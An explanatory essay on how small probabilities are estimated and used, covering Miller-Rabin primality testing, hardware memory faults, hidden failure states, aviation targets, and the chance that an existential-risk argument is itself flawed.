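# Small probabilities in computing and in existential risk

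## What a small probability is and where the numbers come from

Several technical fields routinely deal with very small probabilities. Cryptographers, who design the methods that keep messages and payments secret, accept error rates such as one in 2¹²⁸, a number with 39 digits. Aircraft engineers design against failures they expect less than once in a billion hours of flight. Both groups have learned when they can ignore such a probability, when they can multiply it by another, and how to make it smaller. Philosophers and scientists now apply the same arithmetic to existential risks, which are risks of human extinction or of an equally permanent loss of humanity's potential. The question is which of these habits stay sound when the small probability is the chance of a catastrophe that could end humanity, or the chance that one person's work prevents it.

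A small probability can come from a theorem or from an argument that may be mistaken. Encryption software needs large prime numbers, and OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, tests for them in the file *bn_prime.c*. The file sets the test to run at least 64 rounds, and a theorem implies that it should then pass a non-prime at most once in 2¹²⁸ trials. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) describes a hypothetical scientific report that gives a catastrophe, such as the destruction of the planet, a chance of one in a billion. That figure is less extreme than OpenSSL's, but it rests on an argument by people who may have made a mistake.

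### Where the numbers come from

The bound on a primality test's error probability comes from a proof, not from watching the test run 2¹²⁸ times. It holds for every non-prime number as long as the program does what the theorem assumes.

Other small probabilities come from counting. To estimate how often careful people make mistakes in simple arithmetic, Ord and colleagues looked at hospitals, where such mistakes can be fatal. Across several studies, a median of roughly 5% of drug administrations involved errors, and between 15% and 40% of those errors concerned the dose, which gives a dose error rate of about 1–2%. Such counts can vary widely between studies, and the error rates behind the 5% median ranged from 1.2% to 31%.

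Scientists can use physics to calculate the probability of events that are too rare to count. To find the chance that a particular asteroid will hit the Earth, astronomers use a theory of gravity and the measured positions, velocities and masses of the bodies to compute their paths. Errors in the theory, the measurements or the computation can make the result wrong.

Some small probabilities come from expert judgement. Ord and colleagues use it when they reason from the hospital data that one mistake in a thousand simple calculations "does not seem unreasonable" for people who assess risks. Many forecasts about the distant future have no comparable data behind them, and the computer scientist Boaz Barak, in *Why I am not a longtermist*, doubts that such forecasts can be precise at all. (Longtermism is the view that improving the very long-run future is a key moral priority.) Physicists, Barak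 points out, do not report three significant digits from an instrument accurate to one, and for events decades away even an estimate to the nearest power of ten may be optimistic. If one of 1,000 experts raises their estimate by a single percentage point, which in Barak's example could happen because of what they ate for breakfast, the average moves by 0.001 of a percentage point, or 10⁻⁵.

Some well-known figures are targets. In *AC 25.1309-1B*, its guidance to aircraft makers, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) calls a failure "extremely improbable" when its average probability is on the order of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour or less. The number goes back to the Concorde supersonic airliner. In the 1960s, British regulators put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and roughly estimated that a tenth of them came from the design of aircraft systems. That gave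 a ceiling of 10⁻⁷ per hour for all such failures together. Adding up every possible failure proved impractical, so the regulators assumed at most a hundred catastrophic ones and allotted each an equal share, 10⁻⁹. The International Federation of Airworthiness instead starts from about four systems accidents per ten million hours and presents the target of one as an improvement. Either way, no one measured 10⁻⁹, and the FAA warns that its values are not the accident rates it expects.

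### The basic terms

The same mathematics applies wherever the numbers come from. A probability is a number from 0 to 1, a certain outcome has probability 1, and the probability that one of several mutually exclusive outcomes happens is the sum of their probabilities. These rules let anyone compute new probabilities from known ones. But the starting probabilities must come from elsewhere, except in the trivial cases of 0 and 1, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) notes.

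In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Bostrom defined an *existential risk* as one whose bad outcome would wipe out intelligent life that began on Earth or drastically and permanently reduce its potential. Permanence matters more than the death toll. A plague that killed four billion of the eight billion people alive would not count if the survivors rebuilt, but a disaster that killed fewer and permanently prevented recovery would. Bostrom puts a conventional world war among the risks that humanity could endure, however horrible.

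A *frequency* is the number of times something happened divided by the number of occasions on which it could have. Fifteen wrong doses in 1,000 administrations make a frequency of 0.015. It can be hard to choose which occasions to count. A man who does not smoke has one death rate as a non-smoker and another as a male non-smoker, and the counts don't determine which rate applies to him. The mathematician Richard von Mises went further and held that the phrase "probability of death" "has no meaning at all for us" when applied to a single person.

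A *degree of belief* is a probability that expresses how confident someone is. A forecaster whose degree of belief in rain tomorrow is 0.3 would think 30 cents a fair price for a ticket that pays a dollar if it rains. Unlike a frequency, a degree of belief can apply to an event that happens once or never. Many philosophers also recognise physical chances, such as a radium atom's tendency to decay, which do not depend on anyone's opinion. Human extinction has no frequency, since it has never happened and could happen only once. Any probability anyone gives for it is therefore a degree of belief, though it may rely heavily on counts and physics.

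A *conditional probability*, written P(A | B), is the probability of A given B. It equals the probability that both happen divided by the probability of B. If a fair die has landed odd, the probability that it shows a 1 is (1/6) ÷ (1/2) = 1/3. Reversing the condition changes the answer, because a die that shows a 1 has certainly landed odd. NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)*, the US government standard for signing electronic documents, warns that the probability that a composite (non-prime) number passes a primality test is different from the probability that a number that has passed is composite. People who generate primes ordinarily need to know the second probability.

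The *law of total probability* joins conditional probabilities into an overall one:

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a deliberately poor primality test passes every prime and 1% of composites, and 1% of the numbers it tests are prime. The overall chance of a pass is 1 × 0.01 + 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0199, of which composites contribute 0.0099. So about half of the numbers that pass are composite, even though the test errs on only 1% of composites. NIST warns about this difference between a test's error rate on composites and the probability that a number that passes is composite.

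Two events are *independent* when learning that one has happened leaves the probability of the other unchanged. The chance of both equals the product of their separate chances only if they are independent. Two dice both show a six with probability 1/6 × 1/6 = 1/36. On a single die, "odd" and "shows a 1" are not independent. Multiplying their chances gives 1/2 × 1/6 = 1/12, but the true chance of both is 1/6. The FAA requires the engineer to show that failures are independent, and treats any set of failures that can't be shown to be independent as one failure.

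*Expected value* is the value of each outcome multiplied by its probability, summed over the outcomes. A lottery ticket that has a one-in-a-thousand chance of winning $500, and is otherwise worth nothing, has an expected value of 50 cents. Even a very small probability can give a large expected loss if the stakes are large enough. Ord and colleagues count the destruction of the Earth as at least as bad as 6.5 billion deaths, the population when they wrote, so a one-in-a-billion chance of it is an expected loss of at least 6.5 lives. Some people prefer decision rules that give extra weight to avoiding bad outcomes, and they would treat 6.5 deaths as a minimum.

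### A scale of reference points

The table runs from errors that happen every week in a hospital down to errors that no one is ever likely to see. It gives powers of two with their rough decimal equivalents.

| Probability | Event | Unit | Origin | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 × 10⁻² | Wrong dose of a drug | per administration | counted | Ord and colleagues |
| 10⁻³ | Mistake in a risk assessor's arithmetic | per simple calculation | judgement | Ord and colleagues |
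| 4 × 10⁻⁴ | Decay of a given radium atom | per year | physics | Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy |
| 6.3 × 10⁻⁵ | Retraction of a biomedical paper | per paper published | counted | Ord and colleagues |
| 10⁻⁷ | Any catastrophic failure of an airliner's systems | per flight hour | target | FAA |
| 10⁻⁷ | Large asteroid impact | per century | converted from the yearly figure | Ord and colleagues |
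| below 2 × 10⁻⁹ | Creation of dangerous "strange matter" by the RHIC particle collider | per year of operation | physical calculation | Ord and colleagues |
| 10⁻⁹ | One particular catastrophic failure of an airliner's systems | per flight hour | target | FAA |
| 10⁻⁹ | Large asteroid impact | per year | expert estimate | Ord and colleagues |
| below 10⁻¹² | Planetary disaster caused by particle accelerators | per year | physical calculation | Ord and colleagues |
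| 2⁻¹⁰⁰ ≈ 8 × 10⁻³¹ | Accepted "prime" that is really composite | per prime generated | target, backed by proof | NIST |
| 2⁻¹²⁸ ≈ 3 × 10⁻³⁹ | Composite number that passes the test | per number tested | proof | OpenSSL |

The two lowest entries both rest on theorems, and some eighteen powers of ten separate them from the smallest figure that physicists calculated.

A probability such as 10⁻⁹ is incomplete without its unit. An asteroid impact and a particular airliner failure both have that probability, but the first is per year and the second is per hour. A year has about 8,766 hours, so an aircraft that flew continuously for a year would have about a 9 × 10⁻⁶ chance of that failure, some nine thousand times the asteroid figure. Units also vary within aviation statistics. The International Federation of Airworthiness observes that people state accident rates per flight, per departure or per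 flight hour. At 10⁻⁹ per hour, a ten-hour flight carries ten times the risk of a one-hour one.

The FAA defines average probability per flight hour as the number of times engineers predict a given failure will occur over the operating life of every aircraft of a type, divided by the total hours those aircraft will fly. Suppose a type has 1,000 aircraft and each flies 60,000 hours, for a total of 60 million hours. At the limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour, the expected number of occurrences is 0.06, which fits the FAA's description of an extremely improbable failure as one that nobody anticipates in the life of the type. If there were a hundred different failures of this kind, each exactly at the limit, the expected total would be six.

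The total risk depends on both the probability per use and the number of uses. If a test has a 2⁻¹²⁸ chance of passing a composite number as prime, a computer that tested a billion composite numbers every second for the present age of the universe would have only about one chance in a trillion of passing even one.

A probability for one period can be converted to a longer period by multiplying, but this is roughly right only while the result stays small. A radium atom has a chance of roughly 0.0004 of decaying in one year. Multiplying by 1,600 years gives 0.64, but the true chance is one half, because an atom that has decayed cannot decay again. If the chance is p in each period and the periods are independent, the chance of at least one occurrence in n periods is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. A "one-in-a-thousand existential risk" therefore needs a stated period, since one in a thousand per year comes to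 about 9.5% over a century. Similarly, the chance that one person's work prevents a catastrophe needs a stated amount of work, such as a day or a whole career.

### The heuristics

People who handle small probabilities rely on a handful of heuristics, or rules of thumb. Six of them are candidates for use on existential risk:

1. Ignore an error once its probability is negligible.
2. Repeat a random test to reduce the chance that it gives a wrong answer.
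3. Multiply the probabilities of independent factors to find the chance that all of them occur.
4. Infer from a long record without accidents that the system is safe.
5. Distrust very small numbers, as Barak does with forecasts of the far future.
6. Set a cut-off, and leave any outcome less probable than that out of the decision.

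## Errors small enough to ignore in computing

OpenSSL checks its primes with the Miller–Rabin test, which Gary Miller and Michael Rabin developed around 1976. The test uses random choices to check a number hundreds of digits long without looking for its factors.

### The Miller–Rabin test step by step

The test relies on two facts about primes. The first, Fermat's little theorem, is that if n is prime and a is any whole number from 1 to n − 1, then aⁿ⁻¹ leaves remainder 1 when divided by n. The second is that if n is prime and x² leaves remainder 1, then x leaves remainder 1 or n − 1. This holds because n divides x² − 1 = (x − 1)(x + 1), and a prime that divides a product must divide one of its factors. A composite number can break either rule, and a single violation proves that it is composite.

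One round of the test on an odd number n goes as follows:

1. Halve n − 1 until the result is odd. This writes n − 1 as 2ᵏ × d, where d is odd.
2. Pick a number a, called the base, at random from 2 to n − 2.
3. Compute the remainder of aᵈ on division by n. If it is 1 or n − 1, then n passes the round.
4. Otherwise, square the remainder and divide by n again, up to k − 1 times. If the remainder n − 1 turns up, n passes.
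5. If it never turns up, n is composite, and a is a "witness" to that.

The number 561, which is 3 × 11 × 17, is the smallest Carmichael number, a composite that satisfies Fermat's rule for every base that shares no factor with it. A test that used only that rule would usually miss it. Here n − 1 is 560, or 2⁴ × 35. With base 2, 2³⁵ leaves a remainder of 263 when divided by 561, and repeated squaring gives remainders of 166, 67 and 1. The remainder 560 never appears, so 561 is composite. The square of 67 is 4,489, or 8 × 561 + 1, which makes 67 a square root of 1, and a prime n allows no such roots other than 1 and n − 1.

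A prime passes every round, whatever the base. The test can err only by passing a composite, and Rabin proved that at most a quarter of the possible bases allow this. Gerbessiotis (2026), in *Lectures notes on number theory for computer science*, gives a proof, originally from Louis Monier, that counts those bases. For a base a to pass a composite n, a particular power of a must leave remainder +1 for every prime factor of n, or −1 for every prime factor. (Here −1 stands for one less than the divisor.) For any one prime factor, at most half of the bases give +1, and the same number give −1. The remainders for different prime factors are independent, so the shares multiply. If n has three different prime factors, the share of bases that pass is at most 2 × ½ × ½ × ½, which is a quarter, and more factors lower this limit.

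With two prime factors the same calculation gives only a half, so the proof needs another step. Let n be p × q, with q the larger prime. Dividing n − 1 by q − 1 leaves remainder p − 1, so q − 1 does not divide n − 1. This means q − 1 has either more factors of 2 than n − 1 or an odd factor that n − 1 lacks. Either one cuts the share of bases that give +1 for q to a quarter or less, so the total is at most 2 × ½ × ¼, again a quarter. Repeated prime factors lower the share further. The number 9 is a borderline case because exactly a quarter of the bases from 1 to 8 pass, but these are 1 and 8, which step 2 never picks.

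Each round draws a new base, so a composite number passes t rounds with probability at most 4⁻ᵗ. For the 64 rounds in OpenSSL, this is 4⁻⁶⁴, or 2⁻¹²⁸. The exact constant matters little, because more rounds can make up for a weaker bound. *Primality Testing* (Valiant and Wootters, 2026) gives a shorter proof that a composite number passes for at most half of the bases, and with that bound 128 rounds are enough to reach 2⁻¹²⁸.

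### From a pass to a prime

As NIST warns, the bound of 2⁻¹²⁸ is not the probability that a number which has passed is composite. That also depends on how rare primes are. Among numbers close to n, roughly one in ln n is prime, where ln is the natural logarithm. Composites therefore outnumber primes by about ln n − 1 to one. Every prime passes and at most a fraction 4⁻ᵗ of composites do, so Gerbessiotis obtains, by Bayes' theorem:

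P(composite | passed t rounds) ≤ (ln n − 1) / 4ᵗ

For a 2,000-bit number (about 600 digits), ln n is roughly 1,386, so the bound after 64 rounds is 1,385 × 2⁻¹²⁸, or about 4 × 10⁻³⁶. This is more than a thousand times the original figure but still far too small to matter. After only five rounds, the difference would matter a great deal. A composite has at most a 1 in 1,024 chance of passing five rounds, but there are 1,385 composites for every prime, so in the worst case a number that passed would have about a 58% chance of being composite.

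Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016) note in *Too good to be true* that random composites are usually much easier to detect than the worst case, because most of them fail the test for far more than three quarters of the bases. But some protocols require a computer to test a number from a stranger, who may have picked a composite that is unusually hard to detect. The density of primes is then irrelevant. The useful figure is again 4⁻ᵗ, the chance that the deception succeeds, which holds because the stranger can't choose the bases.

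### Negligible errors and how they add up

In everyday use, "negligible" means too small to bother about. The mathematician Richard Brent uses it that way in *Uncertainty can be Better than Certainty* (2010), for an error probability below 10⁻⁶, which ten rounds of Miller–Rabin achieve. Cryptographers have a stricter definition. They treat a system's chance of failure as a function f of a security parameter s, such as the length of its keys in bits. The function is negligible if it eventually shrinks faster than the inverse of every polynomial, meaning that for every positive number c, f(s) < s⁻ᶜ once s is large enough.

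By this definition 2⁻ˢ is negligible and s⁻¹⁰ is not, although s⁻¹⁰ is smaller when s is 10. From s = 59 onward, 2⁻ˢ is smaller, and at s = 128 it is 2⁻¹²⁸ while s⁻¹⁰ is 2⁻⁷⁰. A fixed number such as 10⁻³⁰ is never negligible, because it does not shrink as s grows. The definition also guarantees nothing at a particular key length. A system that always failed up to s = 1,000, and failed with probability 2⁻ˢ after that, would have a negligible failure probability.

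The definition is useful because negligible errors stay negligible when a program repeats an operation many times. Suppose a program performs at most sᵐ operations, for some fixed m, and each fails with probability at most f(s), where f is negligible. By the union bound, the chance of at least one failure is at most the sum of the separate chances, whether or not the failures are independent, so it is at most sᵐ × f(s). For any c, the definition guarantees that f(s) < s⁻⁽ᶜ⁺ᵐ⁾ once s is large enough, and multiplying by sᵐ shows that the chance of any failure is then below s⁻ᶜ. For example, if a program performs about a trillion (2⁴⁰) operations and each fails with probability 2⁻¹²⁸, the chance of any failure is at most 2⁻⁸⁸.

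The catch is that the number of chances to fail can be much larger than the number of objects. A hash function turns a file of any length into a fingerprint of fixed length, and a collision occurs when two different files get the same fingerprint. If fingerprints have 128 bits and behave like random numbers, two particular files collide with probability 2⁻¹²⁸. But any two of the stored files could collide, and q files form q(q − 1)/2 pairs. By the union bound:

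P(some collision) ≤ q(q − 1) / 2 × 2⁻¹²⁸

This is the birthday bound, named after the fact that among 23 people, two probably share a birthday. An archive of 2⁵⁰ files, about a quadrillion, contains nearly 2⁹⁹ pairs, so the chance of a collision is about 2⁻²⁹, or one in 540 million. At 2⁶⁴ files, the bound reaches one half, and the true chance is about 39%. An engineer who looked only at the chance for one pair would expect to be safe with far more files than that. Using 256-bit fingerprints is an easy remedy, which lowers the chance for 2⁵⁰ files to about 2⁻¹⁵⁷.

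Nobody has proved that the hash functions in common use behave like random numbers. Valiant and Wootters describe a fingerprint that doesn't need this assumption. The sender treats the file as one large number, picks a random prime below a chosen limit, and sends the prime and the remainder from dividing the file by it. The receiver checks that the copy leaves the same remainder. The check can miss an error only when the prime divides the difference between the original and the copy, and a difference n bits long has at most n distinct prime factors. For a file of about a billion bits, a 57-bit prime is enough to reduce the chance of missing an error to one in a million. The guarantee holds for every pair of files, as long as the corruption did not depend on the prime.

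### Why programmers can trust these numbers

In both the Miller–Rabin test and the prime fingerprint, the probability comes from the algorithm's own random choices. No one has to estimate how often awkward numbers or files occur, because the bound holds for every input, including one that an adversary designed. The rounds are independent by design, since the program makes a new random draw for each one. This requires a working random-number generator. If the generator produced the same base every time, 64 rounds would give no more assurance than one.

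Repeating the test also takes very little time. Brent timed several methods on a 101-digit number, using a 1-gigahertz processor. One Miller–Rabin round took 0.003 seconds and a hundred rounds took 0.3 seconds. The AKS test, which Agrawal, Kayal and Saxena announced in 2002, makes no random choices and in theory never errs. Brent estimated that it would need a year for the same number, and more than 800 years for a 1,024-bit number, the size then of interest in cryptography.

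These conditions rarely hold for an existential risk. A forecaster who estimates the chance of a nuclear war this century can't sample 64 independent centuries at random, and no theorem bounds the error in the worst case. Asking 64 experts is a poor substitute, because they may have read the same books and so make the same errors.

### Hardware faults and hidden failure states

Rabin's theorem describes an algorithm, but a real computer sometimes fails to carry it out correctly. Gunn and colleagues, most of them engineers at the University of Adelaide, calculated how much such failures matter. They study *hidden failure states*, rare conditions outside the stated model in which every test gives the same answer regardless of the truth. In a computer, a cosmic ray can cause one by flipping a single bit of the program in memory from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0.

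To show that one bit can be enough, they compiled a simple function that tests for primes by trial division. The instructions that return "composite" and "prime" differed in exactly one bit. If that bit flips in the "composite" instruction, the function accepts every odd number as prime. They then assumed that the machine code for Miller–Rabin also has at least one such bit.

Data from Google suggest that a memory module has about an 8% chance of an error in a given year. For a module of 4 gigabytes, this means that a particular bit flips in a particular second with a probability of about 10⁻¹⁹. If the program stays in memory for a month, roughly 2.6 million seconds, the chance that the critical bit has flipped by the end is p_f = 2.6 × 10⁻¹³. A composite number is accepted if the bit has flipped, or if the bit is intact and the number passes all k rounds by luck. The probability of acceptance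 is therefore:

4⁻ᵏ × (1 − p_f) + p_f

More rounds shrink the first term but not the second. The table compares the theorem's error bound with the error after a month in memory.

| Rounds | Bound from the theorem | With the memory fault included |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 9.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 20 | 9.1 × 10⁻¹³ | 1.2 × 10⁻¹² |
| 30 | 8.7 × 10⁻¹⁹ | 2.6 × 10⁻¹³ |
| 64 | 2.9 × 10⁻³⁹ | 2.6 × 10⁻¹³ |

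Up to about 20 rounds, repetition reduces the error as expected. After that the memory fault dominates, and by round 64 the actual error is more than 2⁸⁰ times the theoretical one. It is still only about one in four trillion, which most people would accept for a single key. Gunn and colleagues consider even this figure somewhat optimistic, since a real system contains many such checks and a fault in any of them might break it. However, they did not show that the Miller–Rabin code contains the fatal bit.

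Better hardware makes undetected memory errors rarer. With a parity bit, an extra bit that reveals any single flip, an error goes unnoticed only if two bits flip between checks. If the computer checks every tenth of a second, the rate of undetected errors falls from 10⁻¹⁹ to 10⁻³⁹ per second, and the chance of one occurring within a month is about 2⁻¹⁰⁸. Stronger error-correcting codes, which can detect two flips, reduce the contribution of memory faults to far below 2⁻¹²⁸. These figures come from multiplying the chances of separate flips, so they assume that no single event causes several at once. They also cover only memory faults. A bug in the program is a different hidden failure state, which parity bits can't detect.

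The programmer Hal Finney had made a similar calculation more than twenty years earlier. He posted it in a 1994 message, *Are 2048-bit pgp keys really secure?*, to a mailing list for cryptography enthusiasts, during a discussion of false primes in PGP, a program for encrypting email. Finney guessed that a PC with 8 megabytes of parity-protected memory had one parity error a year. A given byte then had a chance of about 2 × 10⁻¹³ of an error in the minute or so it took to make a key. Two errors in the same byte, which parity would miss, had a chance of about 6 × 10⁻²⁶. With about 256 bytes in active use, the total came to 1.4 × 10⁻²³. He concluded that anyone whose primality test had a chance of failure much lower than 10⁻²³ would do better to buy a more expensive PC than to improve the test. About 38 rounds of the Miller–Rabin test reduce the chance of failure to about 10⁻²³.

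Finney's figure for parity-protected memory is about ten orders of magnitude higher than that of Gunn and colleagues, even though his covers a minute and theirs a month. He started from a guess, assumed a much higher error rate, and allowed the two errors to fall anywhere within the same minute instead of the same tenth of a second. The probability of a hardware error is therefore much less certain than the theorem's bound on the test's error. Both calculations still support stopping further rounds of the test once the hardware is the more likely source of error.

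The programming textbook *Structure and Interpretation of Computer Programs* discusses Carmichael numbers, which fool the Fermat test for primes, in a footnote. Only 255 of them are below 100 million. For a very large number chosen at random, the chance of meeting one is smaller than the chance that cosmic radiation makes the computer err in carrying out a correct algorithm. The textbook adds that rejecting an algorithm because of Carmichael numbers, but not because of cosmic radiation, illustrates the difference between mathematics and engineering.

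Hardware errors can also change which of two methods is more reliable. In theory AKS never errs, but the hardware has many chances to fail during a computation that runs for years. Brent would therefore have more confidence in a cryptosystem whose primes had passed Miller–Rabin than in one that used AKS, which could handle only smaller primes. He notes, however, that a hardware error in AKS would usually make a prime look composite, which is harmless. He advises using at least two different algorithms, or a method that produces a certificate of primality that another program can check. A second algorithm can reveal a bug that more rounds of the first would miss.

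### When more agreement means less confidence

In the primality test, a hidden failure state stops confidence from rising. Such a state can also make confidence fall, as in an example from Gunn and colleagues. A Roman pot dug up in Britain is equally likely to have been made in Britain or Italy. British clay contains a trace element, and a laboratory test for it gives the wrong answer 30% of the time. But one pot in a hundred comes from a workshop that added the element during manufacture. Those pots test positive 90% of the time, and half of them are British.

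Every test on the pot is positive. The table gives the probability that the pot is British, computed from these assumptions by Bayes' theorem.

| Positive tests in a row | If no pots were contaminated | If 1% were contaminated |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% |
| 3 | 93% | 91% |
| 5 | 98.6% | 95.4% |
| 10 | 99.98% | 90% |
| 20 | above 99.999% | 62% |

Confidence that the pot is British peaks after five positive tests, then falls towards 50%. An ordinary British pot has only a 70% chance of passing each test, so it should produce some negative results. Fewer than one in a thousand such pots would test positive twenty times in a row. About 12% of contaminated pots would, so twenty straight positives are mostly evidence of contamination, and a contaminated pot could have come from either country.

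With primes, however, even a run of sixty-four passes is never suspicious, because a genuine prime passes every round. The probability of an error therefore levels off without rising. Agreement becomes a warning only when working tests would sometimes disagree. The effect on confidence also depends on how the test fails. If 80% of the contaminated pots were British, confidence would settle at 80%. If the test retained a little accuracy on contaminated pots, confidence would dip and then climb back towards certainty.

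Eyewitness identifications are more like pottery tests than Miller–Rabin rounds. In an experiment that Gunn and colleagues use for their figures, witnesses failed to identify the culprit 48% of the time. Suppose that one police line-up in a hundred is so biased that each witness has a 90% chance of picking the suspect, guilty or not. If the suspect has a 50% chance of being guilty beforehand, no number of unanimous witnesses can raise the probability of guilt to 95%. Even if only one line-up in ten thousand is biased, ten unanimous witnesses are weaker evidence than three. A rule in the Talmud has a similar effect. If all 23 judges of the Sanhedrin, the ancient Jewish court, voted to convict in a capital case, the defendant went free.

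The size of the effect depends on numbers that Gunn and colleagues chose for illustration, such as the 1% of contaminated pots. But a small failure rate is enough to spoil a large amount of apparently independent evidence. This matters for any claim that a catastrophe is very unlikely because many analyses agree, since the analyses may share a mistake.

### Unproved assumptions

Running a primality test again reduces the doubt left by random error, but not the doubt left by an unproved assumption. Miller's original version of the test made no random choices. It tried every base from 2 up to a limit, and its guarantee depended on the generalized Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about where the Dirichlet L-functions equal zero. The conjecture implies that prime numbers are spread very evenly, and Eric Bach used it to show that every composite number n has a witness no larger than 2(ln n)².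 In June 2026 Gerbessiotis still had to qualify the algorithm's answer "prime" with a note that either the number is prime or the hypothesis is false. Running the test again would not remove that doubt, because it would repeat the same calculation.

No one could have put a figure like 2⁻¹²⁸ on that doubt either. Most mathematicians believed the hypothesis, but no theorem supported their degree of confidence. If the hypothesis had been false, the test would have lost its guarantee, though it would not necessarily have been wrong about any particular number.

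The doubt disappeared in November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions that he had found with the company's AI model Claude. He released it as about 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. The mathematician Michael Rubinstein reports the checks in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). His own checks, including one with a second, independently written checking program, finished without errors on 21 November. Five days later a shortened proof of about 76,000 lines passed six checking programs. Using several different checkers follows the same reasoning as Brent's advice to use two algorithms, since a bug in one is unlikely to appear in all the others.

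Miller's test is now proven correct, but it is still slower than testing random bases. For a 2,000-bit number, 2(ln n)² is about 3.8 million bases, some 60,000 times as many as the 64 random ones. On Brent's 101-digit number, at 0.003 seconds per base, Miller's test would take about five minutes and 64 random rounds about a fifth of a second. Key Material's *The Riemann hypothesis and cryptography* (2026) gives "nothing at all" as the short answer to what the proof means for cryptography. Programmers already had an error bound that did not depend on the hypothesis, and hardware errors were a bigger worry than either the error that bound allowed or the chance that the hypothesis was false.

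Encryption depends on assumptions that are harder to avoid. A typical security proof shows that anyone who could break the system with more than negligible probability could also solve some mathematical problem, such as factoring a very large number. Cryptographers believe these problems are too hard to solve in any reasonable time, but they have not proved it. If one of them turns out to be easy, the system is no longer safe, even though the proof is still correct.

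On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased AI models. The companies wrote that the weaknesses "are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed". They did not name the affected systems or publish their methods, and they said the findings posed no immediate threat to the public. The announcement did not change the chance of guessing a random 128-bit key in one attempt, which is 2⁻¹²⁸. But that figure does not measure the chance that a system using such keys could be broken, because an attacker who knows of a mathematical weakness does not need to guess the key.

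In the same statement, Anthropic and OpenAI observe that cryptographic systems earn trust by surviving repeated attempts to break them. Surviving an attack is evidence, but much weaker evidence than passing a round of Miller–Rabin. Attackers learn from one another and tend to miss the same things, so their methods are not a random sample of all possible methods. There is also no theorem that a flawed system will fail three attacks out of four. These systems had passed every public test until a new kind of attacker found weaknesses that had been there all along.

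Both companies now plan to move their own systems to the US government's post-quantum standards by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended. Those standards are meant to withstand quantum computers, and they use different mathematics that the new weaknesses do not affect. Their security, too, depends on problems that nobody has proved to be hard.

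## The chance that the argument itself is wrong

A calculated risk of catastrophe, like a security proof, holds only if its assumptions do. In *Probing the Improbable*, Ord and colleagues imagine a report that puts the risk of a catastrophe at one in a billion, and they conclude that its readers should often settle on a noticeably higher figure.

### From the reported figure to the reader's own

Let X stand for the catastrophe and A for the report's argument being sound. *Argument failure*, or "not A", means that the argument is unsound in its theory, its model or its calculations. The reasoning has four steps:

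1. The reported figure is P(X | A), the chance of catastrophe if the argument is sound. Scientists can allow for doubt about one part of their argument, but not fully for the failure of the whole, which would take a further argument about the first.
2. The reader needs P(X), the chance of catastrophe whether or not the argument is sound. By the law of total probability, P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).
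3. P(not A) may well be much larger than one in a billion. Among a billion arguments that all looked watertight, many would have hidden flaws.
4. If the argument fails, the chance of catastrophe could be almost anything, and nearly every possible value is above one in a billion.

The second term of the formula can therefore be far larger than the first. Suppose the argument looks very solid, so that its chance of failure is one in a thousand. Suppose also that the catastrophe would be unlikely even then, again with a chance of one in a thousand. The result is:

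P(X) = 10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ ≈ 1.001 × 10⁻⁶

This is about a thousand times the reported figure. If the catastrophe happened, the odds would be about a thousand to one that the argument had been flawed rather than that the world had been unlucky.

The table keeps the same two assumptions and varies the figure in the report.

| Chance in the report | Chance after allowing for argument failure |
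|---|---|
| 10% | 9.99% |
| 10⁻³ | 10⁻³ |
| 10⁻⁶ | 2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻⁶ |
| 0 ("impossible") | 10⁻⁶ |

Correcting for the chance that the argument is wrong barely changes a reported chance of 10%, but it raises any much smaller chance to at least about one in a million. Even a catastrophe that scientists call impossible is impossible only if their current beliefs are right. The correction matters more when the stakes are high. An extra one-in-a-million chance of a house fire wouldn't justify a study, but the same extra chance of a billion deaths is an expected loss of 1,000 lives.

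### Theory, model and calculation

Risk analysts usually separate doubt about a model from doubt about the numbers they put into it. Ord and colleagues find this too crude because it leaves out plain mistakes and errors in the background theory. They divide an argument into theory, model and calculation. In an asteroid forecast, the theory might be Newton's mechanics, the model adds the measurements and a decision about whether to include other planets, and the calculation gives the chance of a collision.

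Theories and models don't have to be perfectly true. They have to be *adequate*, which means accurate enough for the question. Newton's mechanics is adequate for most asteroids and useless for the orbits of electrons. If T means that the theory is adequate, M that the model is, and C that the calculations are correct, then:

P(A) = P(T) × P(M | T) × P(C)

The last factor is treated as independent of the others because arithmetic can be right even when the model is wrong. This is a simplification, since a hurried team may be careless about both the model and the arithmetic.

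Lord Kelvin's estimate of the age of the Earth is an example of a failed theory. Kelvin calculated 20 to 40 million years from the Earth's temperature and the way it conducts heat. Nobody yet knew about radioactivity, which generates extra heat inside the planet. Ignoring radioactivity today would be a modelling error, so the line between theory and model depends partly on what people know at the time. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test, by contrast, understood the theory, but their model left out a reaction of lithium-7, and the bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8.

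Calculations also fail because of ordinary mistakes. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones. A bug in a standard search routine in the programming language Java went unnoticed for nine years because it appeared only with very large lists. Such errors are a particular worry in calculations about rare disasters, because the conditions that expose the errors are also rare.

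### How often arguments fail

No one has reliable statistics on errors in risk assessments, so Ord and colleagues use figures from other fields. Journals retract about six in 100,000 biomedical papers. In one statistical model, the rate would be between 0.1% and 1% if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Some retractions follow misconduct, but honest errors account for 62%. The retraction rate is a lower bound on the rate of serious flaws, because journals retract a paper only when its flaw is both important and easy for other scientists to see.

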